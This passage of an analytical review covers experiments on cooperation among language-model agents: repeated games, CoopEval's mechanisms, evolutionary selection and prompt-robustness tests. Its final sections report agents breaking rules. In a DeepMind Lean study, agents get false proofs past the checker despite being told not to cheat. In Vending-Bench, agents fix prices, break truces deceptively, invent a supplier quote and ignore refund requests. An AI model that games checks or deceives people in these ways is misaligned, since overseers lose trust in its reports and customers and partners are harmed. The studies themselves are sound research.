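His comparison of companies also mixes the two groups. Four of Anthropic's six models met only fixed strategies, compared with three of OpenAI's eight and two of Google's six. But the companies still rank in the same order when the groups are separated. The average rates are 70% for Anthropic, 46% for Google and 42% for OpenAI among the frontier models, and 40%, 30% and 22% among the others.

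Comparisons within a group are fairer, but the models may still not have faced exactly the same opponents. All nine frontier models were supposed to play against the same list of strategies, yet the dataset contains 90 cooperation games for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model partly causes its opponents' behaviour, because many opponents cooperate only with players who cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano had the same set of possible opponents, but those opponents had just cooperated with Gemini 62% of the time and with GPT-5 Nano only 31%. Such differences are not always errors to correct. Researchers should hold *x* constant if they want to know how a model responds, but let the opponents react if they want to know how well a group containing the model will do.

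### Copies, fixed strategies and cross-play

In self-play, the opponent cooperates at the same rate as the model, so small lapses accumulate. If two copies both cooperate in round one and then follow the same *p* and *q*, their expected cooperation rate in each later round is *q* + (*p* − *q*) times the previous round's rate. With Opus's figures, the rate falls to 93% in round two, 86% in round three and 59% in round ten. With Gemini 3 Flash's figures, it falls to 21% in round ten, although the two models' values of *p* differ by only nine points.

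If the game continued, the rate would approach *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*), which is 38% for Opus and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus would recover more often from mutual defection because its *q* is higher. These rates are only illustrative because Affonso's figures pool ten games and include final-round defections. Two copies that never defect first would keep cooperating.

Self-play suits questions about settings where everyone uses the same model, but it predicts poorly how a model will behave with different models. Affonso compared self-play with cross-play, in which different models play each other, and found that most of the sixteen models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves. Self-play can also leave a model's response to free riders or low offers untested, as the punishment and ultimatum experiments showed.

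Fixed strategies make *p* and *q* easier to measure, because the researcher knows the opponent's rule and can use the same one for every model. But the average over a set of strategies depends on the mix the researcher chooses. With equal numbers of constant cooperators and constant defectors, the formula gives Opus a rate of 49%. The rate rises to 71% with three cooperators for each defector and falls to 27% with three defectors for each cooperator.

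Affonso used 13 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, a version that forgives 10% of defections, a version that starts by defecting, and a strategy that chooses at random. Some of these strategies overlap. "Mirror" copies the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, and "anti-mirror" does the opposite, as reverse tit-for-tat does. The average across strategies therefore gives these two rules extra weight. Reporting the result against each strategy separately avoids this problem.

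Full cross-play, in which every model meets every other, shows which combinations of models cooperate and which model earns more when they don't. Axelrod used the same format for his computer tournaments around 1980, with programs instead of language models. Tit-for-tat won, although it can never earn more than its partner in a single match. It did well because it reached mutual cooperation with many of the other entries, so its success depended on which other programs were entered.

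The last column of the table gives the number of model replies needed per round of one two-player game.

| Design | What it shows | Main weakness | Replies per round to add a 17th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | What happens when everyone uses the same model | May never produce the behaviour the researcher wants to see a response to | 2 |
| 13 fixed strategies | How a model responds to a known rule | The average depends on the choice of strategies | 13 |
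| Cross-play, including copies | How each pair of models plays together | Results change when the set of models changes | 34 |

Cross-play becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Sixteen models form 136 pairs, counting each model with itself, and 25 models form 325. Including Affonso's nine frontier models, with five trials per pair in all 38 games, would have required almost 36,000 more trials. A trial with Opus 4.6 cost about 15 cents, around 30 times as much as one with the cheapest models.

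In all these designs, models choose from a short list of moves. In Concordia, an open-source framework by Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), agents instead act through ordinary language in simulated situations. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a Concordia contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 turned attention to social dilemmas of this kind. Smith and colleagues (2025) reported on how well the agents generalised across its scenarios. Such scenarios are closer to real negotiations, but free text is harder to classify as cooperation or defection, so researchers cannot calculate *p* and *q* as directly.

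### CoopEval: the same models under different mechanisms

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, combines cross-play with a comparison of mechanisms. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. There were 36 line-ups of models in the two-player games and 216 in the three-player game, and each line-up played each game three times. Each model made 8,586 decisions.

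The four games were these.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator earns 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it, and each contributed point returns 0.5 to everyone.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns 2 more than it and the other earns 2 less. Each player wants to go just below the other, which leads both down to 2.
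- In the trust game, the sender has already invested $1 and decides whether to add $4. At the same time, the receiver decides whether to share the quadrupled total equally or keep it.

#### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the mechanisms work.

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to past defections. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point now. If the other player then defects for the rest of the game, the defector loses 1 point in every later round. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 points.

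Under the reputation mechanism, partners change, but players can see each new partner's record, so a later partner can punish a defection. But a player who defects to punish a defector also looks bad. The fuller version of the mechanism also shows the games of that partner's earlier partners, which helps players distinguish justified punishment from free riding.

**Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses and defects, delegating earns 1, the same as defecting. A player therefore never earns less by delegating to this mediator than by refusing.

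In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose each cooperator collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and both earn 2. If only one does, the cooperator earns 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector earns 3 − 2 = 1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

In the mediation and contract experiments, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and all players voted for the proposals they approved of. Each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract experiments, whether to accept the winning contract.

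Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has a Nash equilibrium *s*\* and another outcome *a* that every player prefers, then each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium in which players earn what they would at *a*. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. In each case, the proof has players follow *a* as long as everyone else does and switch to *s*\* after a deviation.

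For mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that players would want to carry out the threat if somebody deviated. For the simpler version of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium, which does not require this. The same weaker result applies when players see only a limited number of past rounds, as in the experiments.

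Under the theorem, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Some familiar arrangements do not make cooperation possible at all. For example, if players can only talk without commitment before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is still the dominant strategy.

#### Results without a mechanism and with one

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for all four games together come from their paper. The scores for single games come from applying the same rescaling to the payoffs they report.

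| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
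| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, with or without reasoning. They were following the instruction to maximise their own points. The rise in cooperation under the mechanisms is more informative because the models still had that goal.

Contracts did best overall, and their advantage was largest in the public goods game. Under 94% of the contracts the models proposed in that game, contributing was at least as good for a player as withholding, no matter what the others did. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Both mechanisms also have an advantage over the sanctioning groups in earlier experiments, because the program enforces the agreement and nobody has to pay to punish.

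The next table gives the average scores by model.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, partner only | Reputation, earlier partners too | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.085 | 0.627 | 0.284 | 0.146 | 0.868 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.133 | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 0.853 | 1.138 |
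| GPT-5.2 | 0.143 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | −0.132 | 0.496 | 0.344 | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 | 0.535 | 0.399 | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0.778 |

These scores measure earnings, not cooperation. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated most and earned least, because the others defected against it. Its score is below 0, so it would have earned more if everyone had defected. The Gemini scores above 1 are possible because contracts can move points between players.

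Claude's low score under contracts comes mainly from the public goods game, where it earned 0.846 ± 0.624 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned under universal defection. Its average over the other three games would be 0.85, above GPT-5.2's 0.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, but with only three repetitions of each line-up, a few bad agreements could have produced the low score.

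#### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, from an overall score of 0.587 with repetition to 0.321 when models saw a new partner's record, and to 0.227 when they also saw the records of earlier partners. In theory, the extra information should make it easier to punish the right players, but the models may have handled the longer, more complicated history badly.

In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions also withheld their contribution or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Later, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. A reputation system needs the opposite, with a good record earning a partner more cooperation than no record.

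In the prisoner's dilemma with only the partner's record, average earnings fell as the chance of another round rose, from 1.54 points at 70% to 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%. This was also surprising, because a shorter expected future should weaken cooperation by leaving less time to benefit from a good reputation.

Comparing the repetition and reputation games does not isolate the effect of changing partners. In the repetition games, some pairs were two copies of a cooperative model, which could keep cooperating with each other. When partners changed, any player could meet a defector, and if it defected in return, its record could make the next partner less willing to cooperate. Researchers could separate these effects by running the reputation games in populations made up of a single model.

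### Letting successful models spread

A uniform average gives every model the same weight, although users might abandon a model that earns little. Replicator dynamics describes this process. After each step, a model's share of the population grows if it earned more than average and shrinks if it earned less. Tewolde and colleagues used the rule

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff),

where the payoff is what the model earns on average against the current population.

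Suppose half of a population always cooperates in their prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators earn (2 + 0)/2 = 1 point on average, and defectors earn (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The new weights are 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.611. Dividing each by their sum gives 47.5% cooperators and 52.5% defectors. After 50 steps, fewer than 1% are cooperators, and average earnings have fallen from 1.5 points to almost 1.

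Repetition changes the outcome. Suppose half the players now use tit-for-tat, the other half always defect, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The average earnings per round, with each round weighted by its chance of being played, are as follows.

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Average in a half-and-half population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
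| Always defect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Tit-for-tat earns more than defectors and spreads, unless it starts with less than 25% of the population, in which case defectors earn more and take over. The final result can therefore depend on the starting shares, and Tewolde and colleagues always started with equal shares of their six models.

Selection favoured cooperation when a mechanism made it profitable. Over 1,000 steps, the average score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 under mediation and from 0.801 to 0.999 under contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021.

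Only the models' shares changed during this process. The payoffs came from games the models had already played, so no model learned to cooperate. A score near 1 means that the surviving models cooperated with one another, not that all six did. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen, which had done well against models that later disappeared, fell from the second-highest earnings at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

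The procedure can also magnify chance differences in payoff. If one model earns 0.05 points more than another at every step, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 148 (e^5) over 1,000 steps. With only three repetitions of each line-up, a 0.05-point difference could be due to chance. Researchers could check this by resampling the games, repeating the calculation and reporting how often each model survives.

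### Rankings that ignore duplicates

Average scores can also change when researchers include two very similar models. Suppose model M earns 2 points against X and 0 against Y, while N earns 1 against X and 1.5 against Y. N leads on average, 1.25 to 1. Adding a second copy of X puts M ahead, 1.33 to 1.17. CoopEval's two versions of Gemini 3 Flash might have this effect.

Deviation ratings, which Marris and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoid this problem. They treat the choice of a model as a game between users. The method uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over line-ups of models from which no user would gain on average by committing in advance to one model. It selects the strictest equilibrium, in which a user would lose the most by committing this way. It then ranks models by how little a user would lose by committing to them, and repeats the calculation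 to separate the models further. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the ranking.

In CoopEval, GPT-4o had the worst average rank, between 4.8 and 5.5 out of 6, without a mechanism and under repetition, mediation and contracts. The leading models were too close to order with confidence. Under repetition, for instance, the two Gemini versions and GPT-5.2 had average ranks between 2.8 and 3.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate the ratings for reputation because those games do not produce separate results for each line-up.

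Without a mechanism, deviation rating rewards consistent defection, so a good rating is not a sign of a cooperative disposition. Like any ranking, it also does not show how large the gap between two models is, so it should accompany payoffs and cooperation rates.

### Selection over generations

Replicator dynamics keeps each model's behaviour fixed. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, instead let agents pass strategies on. The models they tested are now old, but the design is still useful.

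Twelve agents running on the same model played a donor game. Each started with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. Donors saw information about the recipient's past behaviour, and agents were paired so that recipients never had a chance to give units back to their donors. The game lasted 12 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

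The six agents with the most units then survived to the next generation. Six new agents joined them and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned significantly more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. Claude's strategies included increasingly detailed ways to punish free riders, some based partly on how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o's agents became less trusting over the generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so the strategies that happened to appear at the start may have mattered.

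In another version, a donor could spend units to remove twice as many from the recipient. Claude's societies earned even more with this option, while the other two models did not benefit from it. Since the score is the number of units left at the end, Claude's gain already accounts for the units spent on punishment.

The survival rule makes individual punishments harder to interpret. The prompt told agents to maximise their units but also said that the best-performing half would survive. As in the public goods game, players who compete for rank have a reason to punish anyone, generous or not. Here they also had a reason to give nothing, because an agent that gives away 1 unit loses 3 units relative to the recipient.

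It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes. New agents did not copy the survivors' strategies exactly, and a model may tend to make strategies more generous or more cautious whenever it writes a new one. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that the donor-game study could not rule this out. They addressed the problem in a later experiment on arithmetic, not cooperation.

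Their populations consisted of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for each token of output.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which they randomly chose which agents to remove and whose prompts to rewrite. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the one in the market that fined wrong answers. Without the neutral version, a researcher could have attributed all of that market's improvement to selection.

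A donor game needs the same control, with survivors chosen at random and new agents writing strategies under the same prompts. If Claude's societies became just as generous under random survival, the new agents' rewriting of strategies would be enough to explain their cooperation, without selection for high earnings.

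## Testing whether a result survives new wording, new payoffs or a new setting

Choosing survivors at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, tests only one rival explanation for a group's behaviour. A model may also cooperate because of how the prompt presents the game, or because the game appeared in its training data. It may also act differently in a short game than in longer, more open-ended work. Researchers can test each possibility by rerunning the experiment with one feature changed. Play should stay the same if only the wording changes, but a player trying to earn points should change its play if new payoffs make the old move lose points.

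### Changes of wording

A player has no reason to respond to a prompt change that only presents the same information in another form, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order. But it may reasonably respond to a change that adds content, such as a selfish persona.

Bin Tareaf built a test suite called SILICA that separates changes in presentation from changes in content. Its six re-renderings swap the order of the actions, set out the persona as bullets or as a table, tell the history as a story, add statistics that the player could work out from the history, or give the agents names instead of letters. Its nine content changes add a selfish or a prosocial persona, label the actions in moral terms or by risk, ask for step-by-step reasoning, lower the temperature, shorten the visible history, or use one of two other group sizes. Each test changes one setting from the baseline.

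Bin Tareaf compared about ten runs under each change with 30 baseline runs of the same model in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the naming game. Re-rendering the same content changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), while new content did so in 56 of 111 (50%).

| Change | Type | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two actions swapped | Re-rendering | Qwen3-14B | Cooperation falls by 58 points |
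| Order of the two actions swapped | Re-rendering | Llama 3.1 8B | Cooperation falls by 40 points |
| Persona as a table, not a sentence | Re-rendering | Phi-3 mini | Runs that settle on a common name fall from 90% to 0% |
| Persona as a table, not a sentence | Re-rendering | Qwen2.5-7B | Contributions rise by 21% of the endowment |
| Self-interested persona | Content | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B | Cooperation falls to zero |
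| Self-interested persona | Content | Llama 3.1 8B | Runs that settle on a common name rise from 0% to 100% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Content | Qwen3-8B | Cooperation falls by 99 points |

Qwen3-14B cooperated 85% of the time in the original order, so its rate in the other order was about 27%. A simple model shows how much of its play could be a habit of choosing by position. Suppose the habit decides a share *b* of its choices and favours cooperation in the original order. In the remaining choices, the model cooperates with probability *c* whatever the order. Then

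*b* + (1 − *b*)*c* = 0.85 and (1 − *b*)*c* = 0.27,

which gives *b* = 0.58 and *c* = 0.64. The true share is probably smaller than 58%, because both players were copies of Qwen3-14B and one defection can lead to others in later rounds. A study that randomised the order would report a rate of roughly 56%, which the model shows in neither order. Reporting the two orders separately as well would show how strong the habit is.

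The 11% and 50% overstate how often a change matters, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run had the same value before and after the change. For example, a model that contributes everything under both wordings is perfectly stable but does not count towards the 71 or the 111. However, ten runs may be too few to detect a small effect, so the comparisons outside the 11% and 50% may include some.

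Some content changes alter the game itself, so the fact that results changed in half of the content comparisons doesn't prove that models are fragile. If each member of a public goods group receives 0.4 points for every point contributed, a group of eight earns 3.2 points in total per point contributed, while a group of four earns 1.6. Contributing more in the larger group could be a sensible response.

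Even so, at least one change moved behaviour significantly in 23 of 27 combinations of model and game. Failures were as sensitive to these changes as successes. For example, Llama 3.1 8B never settled on a common name with the baseline prompt, so a researcher who tried only that prompt might have wrongly concluded that it can't.

SILICA also records whether the direction of a human result survives. In the public goods game, people's contributions decline. Of eleven models, only Qwen3-32B showed this decline at baseline. Its contributions also declined under every re-rendering, but in only half of the cells in the content group, counting the baseline. Its average contribution fell from 15% of the endowment to zero, whereas people start at about half, so even when the direction is stable, a model's contributions can differ greatly from people's.

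Other studies have tested wording less systematically. Bin Tareaf cites a 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues in which changing the format of a persona shifted outcomes by tens of percentage points. Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral versions of the dictator prompt, and most of their models kept splitting the sum evenly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a community-project version, but it changed more than the wording, so it is weaker evidence.

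Presenting the same content differently should not change the result, so a researcher can average over the different versions and treat the spread as measurement error. When the content itself changes, there is no correct outcome to compare against. Bin Tareaf's plain persona is a choice like any other, and a model that cooperates under it but defects under a selfish persona has two cooperation rates. A study should report both, with the prompt that produced each.

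### Changing the payoffs to test for memory

A stable result may still come from memorisation, since a model can reproduce the human behaviour reported in published experiments without weighing the payoffs. Bin Tareaf recounts a dispute over this possibility. Ashery and colleagues (2025) reported that groups of models develop shared conventions, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that nobody could tell such behaviour apart from the repetition of published experiments.

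SILICA addresses the problem with four versions of each game. The table shows how they could look for the prisoner's dilemma. The stories and numbers in versions C1 to C3 are illustrative and do not come from SILICA.

| Version | What changes | Example | What earns more in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing | Original game, R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1 | Defecting |
| C1 | Story and action names | Two shops choose a long or short working day, same payoffs | Defecting |
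| C2 | Story and numbers | Two shops, R = 4, S = 1, T = 6, P = 2 | Defecting |
| C3 | Which action pays | R = 6, S = 2, T = 5, P = 1 | Cooperating |

A model that recognises the game only by its surface features should play differently in C1. C2 makes the game harder to match to the standard payoffs. In C3, cooperating earns 6 points against a cooperator, while defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. A player who wants to maximise points should therefore cooperate in every round, including the last.

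Three of the ten models with usable data still defected in some final rounds of C3. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine and then defected in 32% of final rounds. It behaved as if the usual argument for defecting at the end still applied, although defecting now lowered its score.

An overall score would hide Qwen3-32B's change in the last round. Bin Tareaf classifies a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit them, and as following the script if no more than 30% do. Qwen3-32B made the better-paying choice every time in the first nine rounds and 68% of the time in the tenth, or about 97% overall. It therefore counts as following the payoffs, even though its last round looks like the clearest sign of the old game's influence.

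Researchers also learn little from C3 about models that always cooperate. Five of the twelve models cooperated in every baseline round. If they also cooperate throughout C3, they may have understood the new payoffs or ignored both sets. C3 is much more informative for Qwen3-4B, which never cooperated at baseline, because a switch to cooperation would be hard to explain unless it had responded to the new payoffs. To test the five that always cooperated, researchers would need a game in which the models' usual move is clearly worse for everyone.

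#### What the old script would prove

Last-round defection in C3 shows that a model did not act on the payoffs in that round, but not which text, if any, it was recalling. Qwen3-32B may have learned the general rule "defect when the game is about to end" and applied it without checking that it still made sense. Hiding the number of rounds in the prompt would test whether the announced ending triggers the late defections. If they continue, something else about the long history is triggering them.

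People might make the same mistake. Bin Tareaf compares his models with published experiments, but none of those experiments used his altered payoffs. Some people also misread public goods games, if Burton-Chellew and West are right. Having people play C3 would show how much of the last-round defection comes from ordinary inattention.

Even if a model follows the new payoffs, it can still answer the familiar game from memory, because it only needs to work out a game when it has no remembered answer. The fixed-offer ultimatum experiment is more informative because researchers can trace a threshold in both versions and see whether it moves.

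How much memorization matters depends on the purpose of the study. It is a serious problem when models stand in for people, because social scientists want to predict experiments that nobody has run yet. It matters less when the study is meant to predict how an agent will act for a client. A purchasing agent that defects near the end of a contract does the same damage whether it remembered the strategy from game theory textbooks or worked it out. The remaining concern is that the agent may not behave this way in situations that look less like the textbook.

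#### Asking the model whether it knows the game

SILICA includes two more direct probes. In the recognition probe, the researcher shows a model the instructions outside the game and asks it to name the experiment. Recognition did not predict any of the behaviour that Bin Tareaf measured. The probe covered at most twelve models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the result fits the possibility that knowing a game's name and relying on its published results are separate. A model may name the prisoner's dilemma, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Tewolde and colleagues' study, and then choose by the payoffs, or it may have absorbed the game's usual pattern of play without being able to name it.

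The priming condition names the experiment in the prompt before the model plays. If play changes, the name has an effect that the instructions alone did not. If play stays the same, the model may have already recognised the game, or it may not use what it knows about it. Only the recognition probe can distinguish these two cases, so the probes are most useful together. The main text of Bin Tareaf's article describes the priming condition but does not discuss its results.

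#### Evidence against simple recall

Seven of the eleven models Bin Tareaf tested contributed more in the last round of the public goods game than in the first, and three contributed the same. This suggests that models don't merely repeat the literature, since the decline of contributions is one of its best-known results. The same game can produce a decline. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that contributes according to what others gave, and its contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%. A model can presumably describe the decline when asked, but in the game it chooses one contribution at a time, and the decline arises from many such choices.

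The same applies to results about whole groups. In human naming games, a committed minority can overturn an established name when it makes up 21% to 25% of the group. For the seven models where Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold, it was 20% for two, 30% for two and 40% for three. No single agent has access to the size of the minority, so even a model that has memorized the published threshold has no obvious way to reproduce it.

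Recall is more plausible when the published result comes from a single decision. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the other player's. People most often ask for 17. Bin Tareaf measured how far the models' choices would have to shift, on average, to match the published human choices, and expressed this distance as a share of the range. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.637 in the 4B model to 0.062 in the 32B model, or from almost six points to about half a point.

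That was the closest match to a human distribution in the study. But Qwen3-32B also showed some of the clearest signs of remembered results in two other games. It was the model that defected at the end of C3, and in the altered ultimatum game it set its threshold at the human value instead of the profitable one. Its score in the 11–20 game could come from human-like reasoning, from memory or from both, and a good match to published data isn't enough to tell which.

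#### When stability is a bad sign

Bin Tareaf calls a finding robust if its direction holds in at least 80% of the tests in at least three model families and if C3 does not reverse it. Only the formation of a common name met this standard. The C3 version of the naming game rewards agents for choosing different names, but the models still tended to converge.

This last requirement seems wrong for behaviour that should depend on incentives. Agents that understood the payoffs would stop matching once mismatching was rewarded. If they keep converging, they may be following a script or ignoring the rewards, which C3 is meant to detect. A finding about naming behaviour should therefore be more credible if the behaviour persists when the list of names is shuffled, but behaviour that persists when the rewards are reversed needs another explanation.

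### From games to open-ended work

The prompts and payoffs above come from short games with a few listed moves. An agent at work can write messages, ignore rules, complain or quit, and nobody tells it which of these counts as cooperation. Two recent experiments show how agents behave under these conditions.

#### A hundred agents and a broken rule

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, message one another, use a shared library of accepted proofs and send reports to a feedback channel. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

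After the agents correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The method spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the other 34 problems. Each problem closed as soon as the checker accepted a solution, so an agent working on an honest proof could lose the problem to one that submitted a false proof.

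About 9% of the agents used the method, and another 5% followed the rules at first but used it later. About 24% objected by warning others or filing reports, and 62% never noticed the method. We can't judge the honesty of this last group, because its members didn't know they could cheat. Among the 38% who did know, 63% objected and 37% cheated.

One objector confirmed the weakness by testing it, warned others publicly and left. Another stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Some proposed better checks, or argued that the cheaters should lose their credit and that the problems should reopen. But no agent could remove a proof, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time.

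Kumari reports that the researchers call this emergent norm enforcement because nobody had told the agents to report one another. But the agents were enforcing a rule from their instructions, not one they had developed themselves. Some of them also had something to gain. The agent that stopped working had found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem, and reopening the problems would have given honest agents another chance. In that respect the objectors resemble punishers in a public goods game more than bystanders with no stake.

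More of the honest agents in the DeepMind study objected to cheating than took it up, which Affonso's repeated games would not have predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after only 0.4% of defections in those games, which might suggest that the honest agents would start cheating as soon as they saw others do it. But Affonso's players could respond to a defection only by defecting themselves, while an agent in the DeepMind study could protest without retaliating. Games with a punishment stage or a vote would be a fairer basis for prediction.

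The percentages also do not describe 100 independent decisions, because the agents read one another's messages, and Kumari describes only one group. An early warning or private tip could have shifted the balance either way. All the agents used the same model, so what they happened to see and lose must explain much of why some cheated and others objected. A single honesty score for Gemini 3.1 Pro would hide the effect of those circumstances.

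#### Price agreements between vending machines

Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current solo version, in which the agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees for a simulated year, and the score is averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

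Dagens describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. The models negotiated under human names and could write to a "management" that never intervened. Early on, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 later proposed truces that it planned to break. Its rivals asked management for fines or disqualification and got no answer, much like the objectors in the DeepMind study.

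According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Comparing how reliably the models kept truces also requires knowing how many each one made. A model that makes 50 truces and breaks 11 keeps 78% of them, while one that breaks its only truce keeps none. Over six runs, Opus 5 averaged fewer than two broken truces per run, and a few long price wars could account for most of them.

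In a prisoner's dilemma between sellers, charging the agreed price is cooperation and undercutting it is defection. But the game leaves out the customers, who pay more when sellers cooperate. The table separates the kinds of conduct that the reports describe.

| Conduct | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an agreed minimum price | The sellers | Customers |
| Charging less than agreed | The undercutting seller, customers | The other sellers |
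| Proposing a truce while planning to break it | The proposer | The sellers who believe it |
| Inventing a competitor's quote | The seller | The supplier |
| Ignoring valid refund requests | The seller | Customers |

Breaking a price-fixing pact is therefore not plainly antisocial, and a competition authority would prefer that the pact be broken. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, before moving towards similar arrangements again. Deceiving rivals about a truce is harder to defend, even if the truce was illegal. The clearest case of antisocial behaviour is the handling of refunds. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Opus 5's reasoning in one run was that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty.

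GPT-5.6 Sol gave honest refunds and, according to TechRepublic, still won. Dagens names Opus 5 as the winner, but the $11,182 average balance it cites appears to be Opus 5's score in the solo version.

Conduct also changed between models from the same company. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and that it found none of those models' deceptive tactics in Opus 4.8. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

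Nobody asked the models to collude, but the agents in Vending-Bench are told to end with as much money as possible. Tewolde and colleagues similarly told their players to maximise their own points. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson points out that an ordinary business objective can make unacceptable strategies attractive. An agent instructed to run an honest shop might behave differently, but the published contests don't vary the objective.

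#### Do game scores carry over?

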